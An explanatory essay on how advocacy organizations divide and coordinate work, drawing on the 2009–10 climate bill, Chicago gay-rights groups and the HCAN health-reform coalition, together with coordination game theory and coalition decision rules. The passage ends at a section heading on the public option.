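# How Advocacy Organizations Coordinate a Division of Labor

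## Why advocacy work is divided, and what has to be coordinated

Advocacy organizations are groups that try to change what governments or companies do. Those that share a cause often have a division of labor, in which each does a different part of the work. One might write policy while another lobbies legislators and others sue, march or spend money on elections. Groups can fit these parts together by watching one another and adjusting (tacit coordination) or by talking and reaching agreements (explicit coordination). Sometimes they do neither, and the campaign depends on luck.

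The attempt to pass a climate law through the US Congress in 2009 and 2010 shows how many jobs a single policy can involve. The bill capped carbon emissions and let companies trade permits under the cap, an approach known as cap and trade. Drafters had to settle how fast the cap would fall and how many permits each industry would get. Lobbyists had to win votes in the House of Representatives, which passed the bill by only 219 to 212, and in the Senate, where it needed 60 votes out of 100. Litigators mattered too, because court rulings had already confirmed that the Environmental Protection Agency could regulate greenhouse gases, which gave supporters an alternative if Congress did nothing. Protest groups could have rallied supporters at the public meetings that members of Congress held in the summer of 2009, but the bill's opponents were the ones who came to shout. Groups that spend money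 on elections also had a job to do, since the House elected in November 2010 included dozens of members who would not bargain over carbon limits at all. The bill had already died by then, because the Senate's majority leader gave up on it in July. In *Naming the Problem*, the political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013) traced the defeat partly to the way supporters had divided these jobs.

### Why one organization rarely does every job

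Insiders persuade decision-makers through direct access, while outsiders pressure them through publicity, protest, litigation or elections. An organization that tries to do both tends to undermine one role by playing the other, because access depends on officials believing that the advocate is reasonable.

In a Chicago case reported in *Niche Activism* (Levitsky, 2007), Rick Garcia, the director of a statewide gay-rights lobbying group, recalled learning that the county board was telling gay-rights activists it was deeply committed to an antidiscrimination ordinance while telling conservative constituents something else. His group told Queer Nation, a protest organization, whose members disrupted a board meeting and threw waffles. Garcia sat there in his suit, shrugged, and let the board understand that he could not control them. Soon afterwards the board president called him in to ask how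 they could move forward. This is Garcia's account, and the president may have had other reasons to act, but it is hard to see how one organization could have both disrupted the meeting and credibly disclaimed control over the protesters.

Protest and election work are hard to combine for a different reason. Winning an election takes a majority, the sociologist Frances Fox Piven explained in The Forge, so politicians look for issues and rhetoric that will hold different groups together. Movements, in her account, rely on "division and polarization." Agitators pick an issue and make trouble over it, which rouses some groups and drives others away. A group with one name and one mailing list would have trouble doing both at the same time.

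Advocacy organizations also specialize to build skill. Levitsky interviewed 31 founders and leaders from 15 gay-rights organizations in Chicago in 2000, and they broadly agreed that a group should get good at one thing. One of them, Garcia, remembered that in the 1970s people expected every gay organization to do a bit of everything, and he was glad that had ended. (Levitsky picked groups already well known for a specialty, so her interviews are better evidence of how specialists think than of how common they are.) Activist trainers now teach the same idea, which they call movement ecology. According to *Social Movement Ecology and Its Implications* (2018), the Momentum training program, whose content has reached thousands of American activists, uses it to explain why no single organization has to "do it all."

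Donors also push groups to specialize. Prakash and Gugerty, in *Advocacy organizations and collective action*, treat advocacy groups as a special sort of firm that competes for money and media attention and offers a distinct product to a well-defined constituency. On that view, a group specializes to survive and needs no agreement with its rivals to do so. Levitsky's interviewees mostly gave a less self-interested reason, that the movement as a whole needed specialists. Both explanations can be true, and leaders may not be the best judges of their own competitive motives.

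The last of these pressures is legal status, which in the United States takes three forms. A 501(c)(3) organization, named for a section of the tax code, is a charity whose donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. It may lobby only to a limited extent and may not support or oppose candidates. A 501(c)(4) organization is a social welfare group that may lobby without limit, but its donors get no deduction. It may also work on elections if that is not its primary activity. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums to elect or defeat candidates, but it generally may not coordinate that spending with candidates or parties.

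A single 501(c)(4) could therefore lawfully draft, lobby, sue, protest and do some election work, but it would lose funding. Donors cannot deduct their gifts to it, and private foundations may not earmark grants for lobbying, as the lawyer James Joseph (2025) reminded local chapters of the League of Women Voters in *Non-Profit & Non-Partisan Training for Leagues in Challenging Times*. In 1966 the Sierra Club, an environmental group, ran four newspaper advertisements against a bill to build two dams in the Grand Canyon and urged readers to mail postcards to their elected officials. According to the Sierra Club Foundation's *History*, the Internal Revenue Service hand-delivered a letter the next day warning that the club's charitable status was in jeopardy. After a two-year legal fight, the club could no longer promise its donors a deduction. A separate foundation, which club leaders had set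 up in 1960 anticipating this, took over the raising of charitable money. The foundation still advises donors, in its *Additional Financial and Regulatory Information*, that gifts to it are deductible and gifts to the club are not.

### What goes wrong without coordination

When several organizations divide the work, four things can go wrong: nobody does a necessary job (a gap), two groups do the same job (duplication), groups ask for incompatible things (contradictory demands), or a group does its job too early or too late (bad timing). The cap-and-trade campaign provides an example of each, though the evidence for duplication is thin.

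The US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), a coalition of large companies and environmental groups, handled the drafting and bargaining for the climate bill, while separate advertising and field campaigns tried to build general public support. Skocpol described this as a clear division of labor but criticized it for leaving out outside pressure, since no national network of local groups was ready to press legislators for a little more than the bill offered.

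Eric Pooley of the Environmental Defense Fund, a member of USCAP, disagreed. In Grist's *Why the climate bill failed*, he wrote that campaigners had always meant to combine inside bargaining with an outside push, and that they had failed in execution rather than strategy. He said they had no time to build a grassroots movement, and many environmental groups with strong local networks stayed out of the fight because the substance of the bill did not excite them. Pooley was defending his employer, but his explanation is the more troubling one for coordination because it suggests that the terms insiders accepted may have lost them the support of the outsiders they were counting on. In Grist's *Harvard professor has it right*, a campaigner with field experience made the related point that ordinary people could not follow the bill and saw no immediate benefit in it for themselves.

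Duplication is harder to establish. The Alliance for Climate Protection, Al Gore's organization, spent roughly $80–100 million a year on persuading the public and claimed field organizers in more than two dozen states. Clean Energy Works, a later campaign, reportedly put about 200 organizers into 28 states and spent some $50 million on advertising. Other donors and green groups spent tens of millions of dollars more on messages. With only 50 states, the two field operations probably overlapped in some. Skocpol does not call this duplication, and the two may have divided the work sensibly where they overlapped. But a great deal of money went into one kind of task while another was neglected.

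Companies in USCAP could make contradictory demands by bargaining over the draft law while belonging to business associations that were likely to lobby against it. A senator might hear a chief executive support the bill and the executive's own trade association oppose it. But allies can ask for more than the insiders do without contradicting them, as long as they all want the same result on the final vote. Health Care for America Now (HCAN), a coalition of unions, consumer organizations and community groups, campaigned for the 2010 health reform law and demanded a public insurance plan that key senators never accepted. In the final weeks it dropped the demand and kept pressing legislators to vote yes.

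Bad timing is the easiest of the four to see. Clean Energy Works began only in the summer of 2009, right after the House voted, when opponents' advertising and protests were already growing. HCAN's main funder had started paying for its state-by-state organizing early in 2008, before there was a new president or a bill. Pooley answers that the climate campaigners saw a brief political opening after the 2008 election and had to move at once. He may well be right, but that means the inside work and the outside work were on different schedules.

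### From no contact to common control

Organizations can tie themselves together loosely or tightly, and they pay for every tightening with some of their independence.

An organization that has no contact with its allies keeps all its freedom but gets no warning of what they are about to do. Even nominal partners can end up with little warning. Van Dyke and Amos (2017), in *Social movement coalitions*, mention a 1960s alliance between activists in Northern Ireland and supporters in the United States, in which the supporters sometimes learned of the activists' protests from the newspaper.

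An organization that shares information gives up some secrecy and control. Its vote counts, plans and weaknesses are useful to an ally, but also to a rival for the same donors, and the ally may be that rival. The organization also can't control how others use what it shares. Once Garcia had tipped off Queer Nation, it was up to Queer Nation to decide what to do. As Levitsky points out, such exchanges are often too brief or sporadic to count as a coalition, but organizations can still divide labor through them.

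Agreed roles go further, because an organization gives up the freedom to choose its own tasks and often the freedom to ask for more than the groups have agreed on. Groups may settle these roles at a coalition table (a standing meeting where independent organizations share information and agree on positions, timing and tasks) or in a shared strategy document (a written plan that several organizations accept). The environmental groups in USCAP, for example, could not defend the compromises they had negotiated with companies and also have their own staff campaign for a tougher bill, so, in Skocpol's account, they steadily made concessions on matters such as free permits for polluters. An organization that accepts a role also comes to depend on the others to perform theirs.

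Members of a coalition with a common budget have to contribute money and staff. HCAN expected each member of its steering committee to assign two staff members to the campaign and contribute at least $500,000 in resources, including $100,000 in cash, though it relaxed the cash requirement to include some smaller minority-led groups. It also planned to sign contracts with a lead organization in each state and enforce them. A group that accepts money on such terms can no longer decide alone how its staff spend their time. The money often passes through a hub organization, which the others accept as the center for strategy, shared services or funds.

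Affiliated entities are legally separate organizations linked by shared directors, staff, name or control, such as a charity and a social welfare group with overlapping boards. A coalition partner that dislikes a decision can refuse it and leave, but an affiliate under the same leadership can, in practice, do neither. Affiliates are still legally expected to keep some distance from each other. Joseph advises them to hold separate board meetings, keep separate minutes and avoid identical boards, even where combining them would be more efficient.

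Groups do not always take these steps in order. USCAP's members made a fairly deep commitment by paying annual dues of $100,000 into a common effort, but its corporate members still remained free to work through other associations. An organization may also share a budget with one ally, exchange gossip with a second and never speak to a third.

### Joint action and division of labor

Advocacy groups divide labor when they take on different roles in a campaign. Ten groups that sign the same letter to Congress are cooperating on a single task. The letter still has nine signatures if one group drops out, whereas a campaign that loses its only litigator has no lawsuit. Joint action mostly requires the partners to agree on wording. Groups with different roles can disagree about a good deal, including each other's conduct, but each has to trust the others to do work that it cannot do itself.

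Levitsky found both patterns in Chicago by mapping which organizations had worked together over the previous year. Cooperation was strongest among groups of the same type. Protest groups added to the crowds at one another's events, and lawyers from different organizations consulted on briefs and occasionally took cases together. Groups of different types cooperated less, but their cooperation looks much more like a division of labor. After Lambda Legal Defense won a lawsuit over same-sex harassment in schools, an education group, the Gay, Lesbian, and Straight Education Network, helped explain to school officials what the ruling meant for them. Lambda considered that publicity key to its litigation strategy.

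Much of the research on coalitions does not distinguish between these patterns. *Lobbying coalitions and their determinants* (Pritoni, Bitonti and Montalbano, 2025) reviewed 80 political science articles. In 12 of them, a coalition was everyone on the same side of an issue, whether or not they had ever spoken. Six required a formal organization, such as an umbrella association. Another 59 required coordinated behavior, which could include sharing information, aligning strategies or lobbying side by side. Researchers can apply that last definition without recording who did what. The review also found contradictory results on whether coalitions gain more influence, and even a clear result would be little evidence of whether dividing the work helps.

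*Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions*, by Heaney and Leifeld, comes closer because it examines what groups contribute to a coalition after joining, not only which groups belong. The most direct comparison is a 2001 study by Jones and colleagues, which Van Dyke and Amos summarize. Across 14 protest events, coalitions drew more participants when one organization led the planning and the others concentrated on turning people out. The sample is small, and higher turnout is not the same as policy change. Planning and mobilizing are also parts of the same protest, whereas the lobbyist, the litigator and the election spender in a campaign work in different arenas and may hardly meet.

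## Coordination without an agreement

Advocates who hardly meet can still divide the work, because each can see roughly what the others are doing. Firms adjust to their rivals in much the same way. Zald and McCarthy (1979) observed in *Social Movement Industries* that firms need not talk to one another, since each can watch what the others sell and with what results. Advocacy groups leave plenty of similar evidence of what they plan to do.

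### What groups can see of one another

Public positions are the easiest evidence of what a group will do to observe, but the least reliable, because a group that promises to fight a law in court may never file a case. Hiring is better evidence. A group that hires three litigators has to pay them whether or not it sues, and it can't easily turn them into field organizers. Published grants show what a group has money to do next. A reputation is hard to fake because it takes the longest to build, and a group known for winning lawsuits has usually won some.

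Levitsky's study of Chicago suggests how easily organizations can see one another's specialties. To choose interviewees, Levitsky sorted the city's gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender organizations by their main tactic, using their websites, brochures and newsletters. She also asked editors at two local gay publishers which groups were well known for what. None of this required inside access, so any director in the city could have drawn up much the same list.

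Groups that watch what their allies do don't have to hold meetings or share secrets, and in American election work they can avoid legal trouble that talking might bring. But a group sees an ally's choice only after the ally has made it, so if two groups choose at about the same time, each has to guess what the other will do.

### Two groups and two jobs

A small game shows how badly the guessing can go. Suppose two groups, A and B, support the same bill, and each must decide whether to spend the coming year lobbying or protesting. If they do different jobs, each gets 10. If they do the same job, each gets only 4, because the second group adds little and the other job goes undone. A group that lobbies also gets a bonus of 1 whatever the other group does, perhaps because donors like lobbying. The numbers are invented, but the situation is common. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

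| | B lobbies | B protests |
|---|---|---|
| **A lobbies** | 5, 5 | 11, 10 |
| **A protests** | 10, 11 | 4, 4 |

Both groups do well if A lobbies while B protests, or the reverse. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, which means that neither group could do better by changing only its own choice. Each group would slightly prefer to be the lobbyist, but both prefer either outcome to a clash. They can't pick between the two outcomes based on the payoffs alone. If both go for the bonus, they both lobby and get 5.

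The game has one more equilibrium, a mixed one, in which each group leaves its choice to chance. Let *p* be the probability that B lobbies. Then A can expect:

- from lobbying, 5*p* + 11(1 − *p*) = 11 − 6*p*
- from protesting, 10*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 + 6*p*

A is willing to randomize only if these are equal, so 12*p* = 7 and *p* = 7/12. The game is the same for B, so A also lobbies with probability 7/12. The two groups then take different roles with probability 2 × 7/12 × 5/12, or about 49%, and each expects 11 − 6 × 7/12 = 7.5. They would also average 7.5 if each director tossed a coin.

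Groups that agreed on their roles would get payoffs of 11 and 10. The group that gave up the bonus would still get 2.5 more than under the mixed equilibrium, so arguing over who gets to lobby makes little sense if the argument risks a clash.

But they don't strictly need an agreement. If A moves first and hires its lobbyists openly, B can get 5 by lobbying too or 10 by protesting, so it protests, and the payoffs are again 11 and 10. Here, observing the other group's choice works as well as talking, provided that one group moves first and can't easily reverse its choice. Experiments support this. In *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments*, pairs of players steered figures toward one of two targets, and fewer rounds ended in a failure to coordinate when players could adjust to each other as they moved.

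Blind choice works less well with more groups. Suppose five groups each pick one of five jobs at random. Any given job goes undone with probability (4/5)⁵, about 33%, so on average 1.6 of the five jobs go undone. All five get done less than 4% of the time. Each undone job also means one group too many on some other job. Real groups don't pick at random, but random choice is the baseline for judging how much their signals help.

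### Focal points

People who cannot talk often manage to coordinate anyway, because something about the situation stands out and each expects the other to have noticed it too. The economist Thomas Schelling called such a thing a focal point. In *Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960), he describes asking an informal sample of people where and when they would meet someone in New York City if the two had arranged nothing. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Many of them probably lived in New Haven, which may explain why they chose the station. A focal point has to be conspicuous and should be unique, but it need not be fair or even convenient. For example, a couple who lose each other in a department store can't count on meeting at the lost and found if the store has several.

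One of Schelling's puzzles closely resembles the choice between lobbying and protesting. Two people each get a sheet of paper, one blank and one with an X on it. Without talking, each decides whether to leave the sheet alone or change it by erasing the X or adding one. If exactly one sheet ends up with an X, its holder gets $3 and the other person gets $2. Otherwise they get nothing. In the mixed equilibrium, they would succeed 48% of the time. In Schelling's sample, 18 of the 22 people who held the X kept it, and 14 of the 19 with a blank sheet left it blank, though that meant settling for the smaller prize. If X holders were paired at random with blank holders, about 65% of the pairs would succeed. Schelling attributed this to the status quo being more obvious than any change to it.

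*Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson 2009) describes a game in which two people can each claim something worth 9. If both claim it, each loses 1, and anyone who defers gets nothing. In the mixed equilibrium, each claims it nine times out of ten and gains nothing on average. If everyone recognizes one of them as the owner, the owner claims it and the other defers, and nobody has to enforce this. For advocacy groups, the equivalent rule is that whoever lobbied last year lobbies this year, so an established niche works rather like property.

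But focal points are weaker than Schelling's examples suggest. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) found that obvious labels help people coordinate when the payoffs are equal but help much less when the payoffs differ even slightly. *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games* (Parravano and Poulsen, 2015) tested this with 288 students, who each picked a slip marked A or B and won money if their partner picked the same letter. With equal prizes, most students chose A, and a random pair would have matched between 72% and 96% of the time, depending on the stakes. When matching on one letter paid one player £5 and their partner £6, and matching on the second letter reversed the prizes, the match rate fell to about 50%. Tripling the prizes did not help. Groups dividing labor have to choose differently rather than match, but like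 these students they face two good outcomes that favor different players. A bonus of 1 on top of 10 is also a proportionally smaller difference than £5 against £6.

So a label alone may not settle who lobbies. But organizations usually see more than a label in one another, because a history of doing a job also changes how much an organization gains from doing it. Suppose A already employs lobbyists, so its bonus for lobbying is 7 rather than 1. A now does better by lobbying whatever B does (11 against 10 if B lobbies, 17 against 4 if B protests). B can work this out, so it will protest without having to guess what A will do. This is probably why visible hires and skills do more than statements of intent to sort groups into roles.

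Repetition also helps, though slowly. In *Self-organized division of cognitive labor*, Andrade-Lotero and Goldstone (2021) had 45 pairs of students search a grid of 64 tiles for a hidden unicorn, over 60 rounds and without talking. Players lost points for every tile that both of them turned over, so they scored better by splitting the grid. Of the 45 pairs, 26 did so, nearly all by settling on an obvious split such as left and right or top and bottom. They needed at least 11 rounds, and most took about 20. In one of the stable splits, one player searched the whole grid while the other did nothing.

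### Niche activism in Chicago

Levitsky used the term niche activism for the pattern she found, in which specialists lend their skills to one another. The 15 organizations she studied fell into four kinds. Advocacy groups lobbied and litigated, and protest groups marched and disrupted. Service groups offered things like counseling and support, while cultural groups worked on attitudes through schools and the press. In her account, nobody assigned the organizations to these niches.

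The groups often relied on one another. It's Time, Illinois, which pressed for transgender rights in the legislature, used data from Horizons, a community center, to argue for legal changes, and encouraged its own members to volunteer there. Lawyers from Lambda Legal Defense supplied information on custody law for the legal workshops of Amigas Latinas, a support group for Latina lesbians and bisexuals. Diana Williamson of It's Time said her group was so cautious that it used to call its picketing "leafleting." When a women's music festival in Michigan refused to admit transgender women, the more confrontational Lesbian Avengers went in with fake blood and made a scene on their behalf.

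Some of this coordination was explicit. The litigators met colleagues from other legal groups twice a year at a national roundtable to coordinate strategy, and they sat together on the board of an AIDS foundation. A better description of Chicago is that groups found their roles without being assigned them and then talked, often briefly, about particular jobs.

They also complained about each other, and virtually everyone Levitsky interviewed mentioned in-fighting. A lawyer at the AIDS Legal Council dismissed work on public attitudes because he thought the fight was about power. Jeff Edwards of Queer to the Left, a protest group, objected that the big advocacy organizations made decisions on issues such as same-sex marriage without consulting anyone else. Virtually all the activists of color felt removed from those organizations' agendas. The members of their own groups cared as much about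 racial discrimination and affirmative action as about gays in the military. Most of these activists still called the lawyers' and lobbyists' work essential, but their complaint shows that tacit coordination can settle which group litigates without giving the others any say in which cases that group brings.

### Competition as the rival explanation

Zald and McCarthy offered an earlier version of Prakash and Gugerty's view of advocacy groups as firms. They argued that groups with similar goals compete for the same money and members, even though they "ought" to cooperate. A group that asks little of its members can let them join other groups too, so it only has to look different from its rivals, not defeat them. Specializing in litigation, lobbying or protest gives a supporter of one group a reason to join another as well. Zald and McCarthy thought such groups in the United States competed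 mainly in this way.

Zald and McCarthy used the NAACP, the civil rights organization, and its Legal Defense and Educational Fund to show what happens when the difference between organizations isn't clear. The two separated in 1957, under pressure from the Internal Revenue Service, so that gifts to the Fund would stay deductible. Few donors noticed, and for 22 years money meant for one often went to the other. In 1979 the NAACP set out to stop the Fund from using its initials. Zald and McCarthy pointed out that the quarrel grew harsher as money for civil rights groups was shrinking.

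Statistical evidence supports part of this account. King and Soule (2008), in *Competition and Resource Partitioning in Three Social Movement Industries*, studied protest organizations in the peace, women's and environmental movements and found that competition led to narrower tactics and goals. But specialized groups were less likely to survive, except in movements where a few organizations dominated.

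Levitsky's best evidence against the competition account is that the most similar groups in Chicago cooperated most, even the three legal organizations, which arguably drew on the same donors. If groups specialize to avoid rivals, the most similar groups should have cooperated least, so this finding counts against a simple version of the theory. The activists' statements about their own motives are weaker evidence because, as Levitsky acknowledges in a note, organizational theorists say that groups compete whenever they need the same limited resources, even if they have never heard of each other.

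The two accounts differ on whether gaps will be filled. Activists who specialize for the sake of the movement should look for jobs that nobody is doing, but groups that specialize to gain money and members will go where the donors are, leaving necessary jobs undone if no donor will fund them. Zald and McCarthy also expected groups to branch out into new tactics when money is plentiful, which would blur their roles at a time when the movement could afford to fill all of them.

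Evidence from activists in one city isn't enough to choose between these possibilities. Levitsky's interviews show that a recognizable division of labor can exist without anyone in charge, and that people who dislike each other's methods can still rely on each other's work. They can't show that the division of labor won anything, or that no work in Chicago went undone, since leaders of existing groups are poorly placed to notice that a group is missing. Her sample of well-known specialists also leaves out most of those that had failed and disappeared, and King and Soule's results suggest there may be a fair number of them. Levitsky thought Chicago was a favorable case because its movement was well established and its members shared an identity that outsiders had imposed on them. This might make it easier for them to think of other groups as "us" than it would be for environmentalists or animal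 rights activists.

### Timing, limits and unwanted jobs

Tacit coordination suits standing roles because groups get many chances to adjust. If the two groups in the game picked new roles at random after each year in which they clashed, the chance that they would still be clashing after three years would be about 14%. A movement that expects to work for decades may tolerate that risk, but a bill may come to a vote only once. *Decentralization, Duplication, and Delay* (Bolton and Farrell, 1990) reaches a similar conclusion from an economic model. Letting people sort themselves out helps find whoever can do a job cheaply, but it can cause delay or duplicated effort. It works well when there is little urgency or when people know a lot about themselves that a planner doesn't, but badly when the problem is urgent and people have less of this private knowledge.

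Groups can time their work without talking if they all see the same public event at once. Schelling thought an "incident" does this for a crowd with no leader, because each person can act on it and be confident of not acting alone. A court ruling or a scandal can do the same for a movement. But much of the timing that matters in a campaign depends on things outsiders can't see. A lobbyist may want the protest to start on the day a private negotiation stalls, and the protesters will not know which day that is unless the lobbyist tells them.

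Allies also find it hard to settle tacitly how much to concede. Schelling observed that someone who has demanded 60% and retreats to 50% can hold there, but if they retreat to 49%, everyone expects them to keep retreating. Allies bargaining over a bill often have no such stopping point. For a climate bill, the obvious choices are to give polluters no free permits or as many as it takes to pass, and no particular figure in between stands out. Schelling wrote of a different problem that "if coordination has to be tacit, compromise may be impossible." *Brook No Compromise* (Yao 2024) models two factions that want different reforms and must agree on one to replace a status quo that suits neither. In the model, even factions willing to compromise delay doing so, and they delay longer when they can't easily tell whether the other side would give way.

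Limits on conduct raise the same difficulty, as the protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle in 1999 showed. Large organizations such as the AFL-CIO, the American union federation, ran the marches, while grassroots groups blockaded the convention center. Rowe and Carroll (2014), in *Reform or Radicalism*, argue that the two wings helped each other, partly by accident. Union lobbying led President Clinton to call for binding labor standards at the last minute, many poorer countries objected, and the talks collapsed, although the unions had wanted the standards and not the collapse. (Accounts differ on how much the street protests contributed.)

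The organizers had explicitly agreed not to destroy property. Then a few dozen people outside the agreement smashed shop windows, and several leading reformers called for their arrest while the police were beating peaceful protesters. Many of those in the blockade disliked the window-smashing too, but they resented the calls for arrest more, and the alliance began to split. Rowe and Carroll think the reformers could have criticized the window-smashing and the police together. Allies have to agree on that kind of response beforehand, because none of them can learn it by watching the others.

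Jobs that nobody wants are the hardest to fill without an agreement. If the bonus for lobbying in the two-group example rises from 1 to 8 for both groups, each gets 12 when both lobby. If one of them protests instead, the lobbyist gets 18 and the protester gets 10. The split is better for the cause, with a total of 28 rather than 24, but neither group will volunteer to protest because it would lose 2 by doing so. A focal point can't help, because the groups no longer have to guess what the other is doing. Both can see that nobody is protesting. The lobbyist could give the protester 3 of its 18, leaving them with 15 and 13, which are both more than the 12 they get when both lobby, but they would have to talk to arrange this.

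## Coalition tables: membership, decisions and assigned tasks

Organizations usually meet at a coalition table to agree on how much to concede or how to compensate an ally for doing an unwanted job. Some tables are little more than a weekly meeting, while others have staff, a budget and a written plan. Supporters of the 2010 Affordable Care Act had both kinds at once, so their campaign is useful for comparing them.

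### A weekly meeting and a funded campaign

Families USA, a charity that represents health care consumers, held weekly meetings of like-minded groups in Washington. The Herndon Alliance was a little more formal. It had a budget of $800,000, according to Perry's *A Nonprofit Push for Change*, and about 200 charities, think tanks, patient groups and others used it to coordinate their public messages. It also gave members tips on handling disruptions at public meetings.

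Groups can easily join loose tables like these and ignore what they hear there. A group that learns three others are already organizing in Ohio can send its own people to Indiana. But if no member wants to work in a particular state, nobody at the meeting can make one go. A table with its own money can hire someone to work there.

Health Care for America Now (HCAN) had that kind of money. Its national campaign manager, Richard Kirsch, had been working for an advocacy group in New York State. In January 2007 he urged USAction, a national network of such groups, to start building a campaign, because a Democratic victory in 2008 would create an opening for reform, he recalled in The Washington Post's *The group that got health reform passed is declaring victory*. By mid-2007, unions, community organizations, online groups and think tanks were meeting. They wrote a statement of shared policy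 beliefs before planning the campaign. The Atlantic Philanthropies, a foundation, gave them a planning grant, and the finished plan ran to 865 pages, according to Kirsch in *What Progressives Did Right to Win Healthcare*. The campaign launched in July 2008, four months before the presidential election.

In *The Impact of Philanthropy on the Passage of the Affordable Care Act*, a case study for the charity evaluator GiveWell, the historian Benjamin Soskis counted more than $47 million in contributions to HCAN. The Atlantic Philanthropies gave $26.5 million, HCAN's partner organizations about $9 million, individuals $6 million (including $5 million from George Soros), and three other foundations a combined $6 million. Atlantic's own list of grants, *Health Care for America Now*, comes to $27 million, but $500,000 of that was for protecting the law after it passed. Kirsch gives a slightly higher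 total of $51 million for the campaign. Few American foundations could have done what Atlantic did, because US rules keep foundations from paying for lobbying, and Atlantic was exempt from them because it was based in Bermuda.

### Who gets a seat, and at what price

HCAN had two levels of membership. A national organization joined by signing a statement of ten principles for reform, but it also had to provide money and staff to get a place on the steering committee. More than 100 groups took part in the launch, according to Health Care for America Now's *Coalition Launches New Campaign for Quality, Affordable Health Care for All* (2008). By November, Children's Defense Fund (2008), whose Action Council had just joined the steering committee, counted more than 530. Early the next year, Politico's *The fight for universal health care* reported a claim of 725, and in June, Kirsch (2009) told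 a House committee in *Statement of Richard Kirsch* that there were more than 1,000. On its website, Health Care for America Now dates all 1,000 to 2008, which does not fit these counts.

Thirteen organizations led the coalition at the launch. Four were unions: AFSCME, SEIU, the United Food and Commercial Workers and the National Education Association. ACORN, USAction and the Center for Community Change brought networks of local organizers, and MoveOn brought an online membership. The others were Planned Parenthood, the National Women's Law Center, the Campaign for America's Future, the Center for American Progress Action Fund and Americans United for Change. Accounts of the founding differ a little. Grassroots Solutions and M+R Strategic Services' *Executive Summary of Findings and Lessons from the HCAN Campaign* names eight organizations that came together in early 2008, and one of them,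 the AFL-CIO, is not among the thirteen.

The $500,000 price of a steering committee seat also appears in the launch announcement. Members could pay most of it in staff and other resources. Inter Press Service gave the same figure in nearly the same words, so it was probably repeating the announcement rather than confirming it. The committee eventually grew to about 20 members. If they supplied all of the $9 million that Soskis attributes to partners, they averaged $450,000 each, which is close to the reported price, though a few rich unions may have paid much more than the rest.

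A high price for joining keeps out groups that only want to be listed as members, and it gives those that pay a reason to stay when the campaign goes badly. It also keeps out poor groups, so HCAN made exceptions. Other tables use an application instead. The National Coalition for Medicare for All, for example, asks organizations to fill in a form to become official members, although more than 325 signed an open letter for the cause in June 2026.

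The financial cost of joining a coalition may matter less to a group than what else it gives up. *Factors that Support Coalition Formation* (2025), ORS Impact's review of earlier research, describes groups weighing access to money, information and political contacts against lost autonomy, compromise and a blurred identity. Groups are more willing to join if they have worked with the other members before. In Win Without War, a coalition against the Iraq war, the personal networks of five people explained which organizations took part. The American Prospect reported that most of HCAN's leaders already knew each other from earlier campaigns.

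### Making decisions and keeping confidences

A table has to settle how many members must agree before it acts. Convergence's *Winning Coalitions Have the Right Kinds of Differences* describes four common rules. Under unanimity, any member can block a decision. A majority rule requires half the members, and a supermajority rule requires two-thirds. Under a consent rule, a leader makes the final decision but first works with each partner to keep the result within that partner's "range of tolerance." The article, by someone who spent seven years studying social justice coalitions, argues that which rule a table picks matters less than whether the rule is clear and the table sticks to it.

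A large table can't do much by unanimity. Suppose each member would accept any proposal with 95% probability, independently of the others. Thirteen members, the size of HCAN's first steering committee, would all accept it about 51% of the time, and 20 members about 36% of the time. If the 13 considered ten demands, about five would pass unanimously, while nearly all would pass by a two-thirds vote. Real allies should do better because they tend to object to the same things and can bargain, but unanimity still becomes less likely with every member who joins.

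Voting is faster than reaching consensus, but coalition members are independent organizations, and those that lose a vote can leave, withdraw their money and tell reporters why. Many tables therefore avoid votes and talk until nobody objects. People's Health Movement's *Building a Movement for Health* warns that consensus can be slow and can give one person a veto. It adds that groups in Italy noticed that "consensus" often meant only that nobody voted, which hid the real differences in power.

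Tables can also let members opt out of a position and keep their seats. Opt-in tables go further by having a central body set the strategy and letting members join whichever efforts suit them. ORS Impact's *Coalition Conditions for Success* (2025) recommends this because the central body does not need everyone's agreement for each decision. The drawback is that a necessary job may get no volunteers, which is the problem the table was meant to solve.

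HCAN dealt with much of this by having its members accept the ten principles, the hardest matter to settle, before there was a bill to argue over. The steering committee then ran the campaign. An Atlantic official told Soskis that the principles kept the groups pushing from outside rather than asking to help draft the bill. Atlantic's evaluators considered the principles the main reason the coalition held together.

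It is harder to keep information confidential at a big table. Convergence recommends regular meetings and shared minutes, but minutes that go to 1,000 organizations are practically public, and some information is useless once the other side has it. HCAN's national staff met House aides every week or two to learn which legislators were wavering and whether public pressure or a quiet approach would work better on each. They passed this on to the state groups that could use it. In the two weeks before the House vote in November 2009, members of HCAN's legislative committee spoke every morning with aides in supportive offices, while the campaign concentrated on 71 representatives who were leaning one way or the other. Aides are more likely to talk frankly to a small committee because they know who is listening.

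### National lobbying and state field work

HCAN's national office set the strategy, dealt with congressional staff, bought advertisements and wrote the talking points. State organizations did most of the field work. HCAN built local coalitions in 44 states (Soskis counts 43) through USAction, ACORN and the Campaign for Community Change instead of hiring organizers from outside. These groups already had members, local contacts and some acquaintance with their representatives.

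Steering committee members also took on work that suited them. Campaign for America's Future (2008) promised to supply the coalition with research and analysis and to put forward policy experts. MoveOn helped with online organizing, and unions turned out their members. According to the launch announcement, each member would do only what its tax status allowed, so the law had already ruled out some assignments.

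Under its contracts, HCAN paid state groups a set sum for producing a set number of calls to legislators, meetings, press conferences and news stories. HCAN spent more than $17 million on field work, 90% of which went to state groups. It spent more, a bit under $20 million, on advertising, although Kirsch had said at the launch that the "heart and soul" of the campaign lay outside Washington.

The lobbyists and the field organizers gave each other information that neither could easily have gathered alone. State groups reported how many calls and visits each office was getting. HCAN passed the numbers to the Speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, who could use them when a nervous Democrat said that constituents were against the bill. State groups also pushed legislators who already supported reform to be more vocal about it. In October 2008 the Pennsylvania coalition scheduled a big rally in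 Philadelphia to publicize legislators who had endorsed the principles. Senator Bob Casey had not yet endorsed them when the rally was scheduled, but he agreed to a few hours before it began. According to Marc Stier, who ran the Pennsylvania campaign, Casey became one of the leading supporters of reform in the Senate.

The arrangement worked less well in states with few existing progressive organizations. It also strained relations with the White House, which initially objected to HCAN's attacks on insurance companies because it was trying to make deals with the companies. When Kirsch asked someone there about combining inside and outside work, the person said there was no outside game.

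### The dispute over the public option

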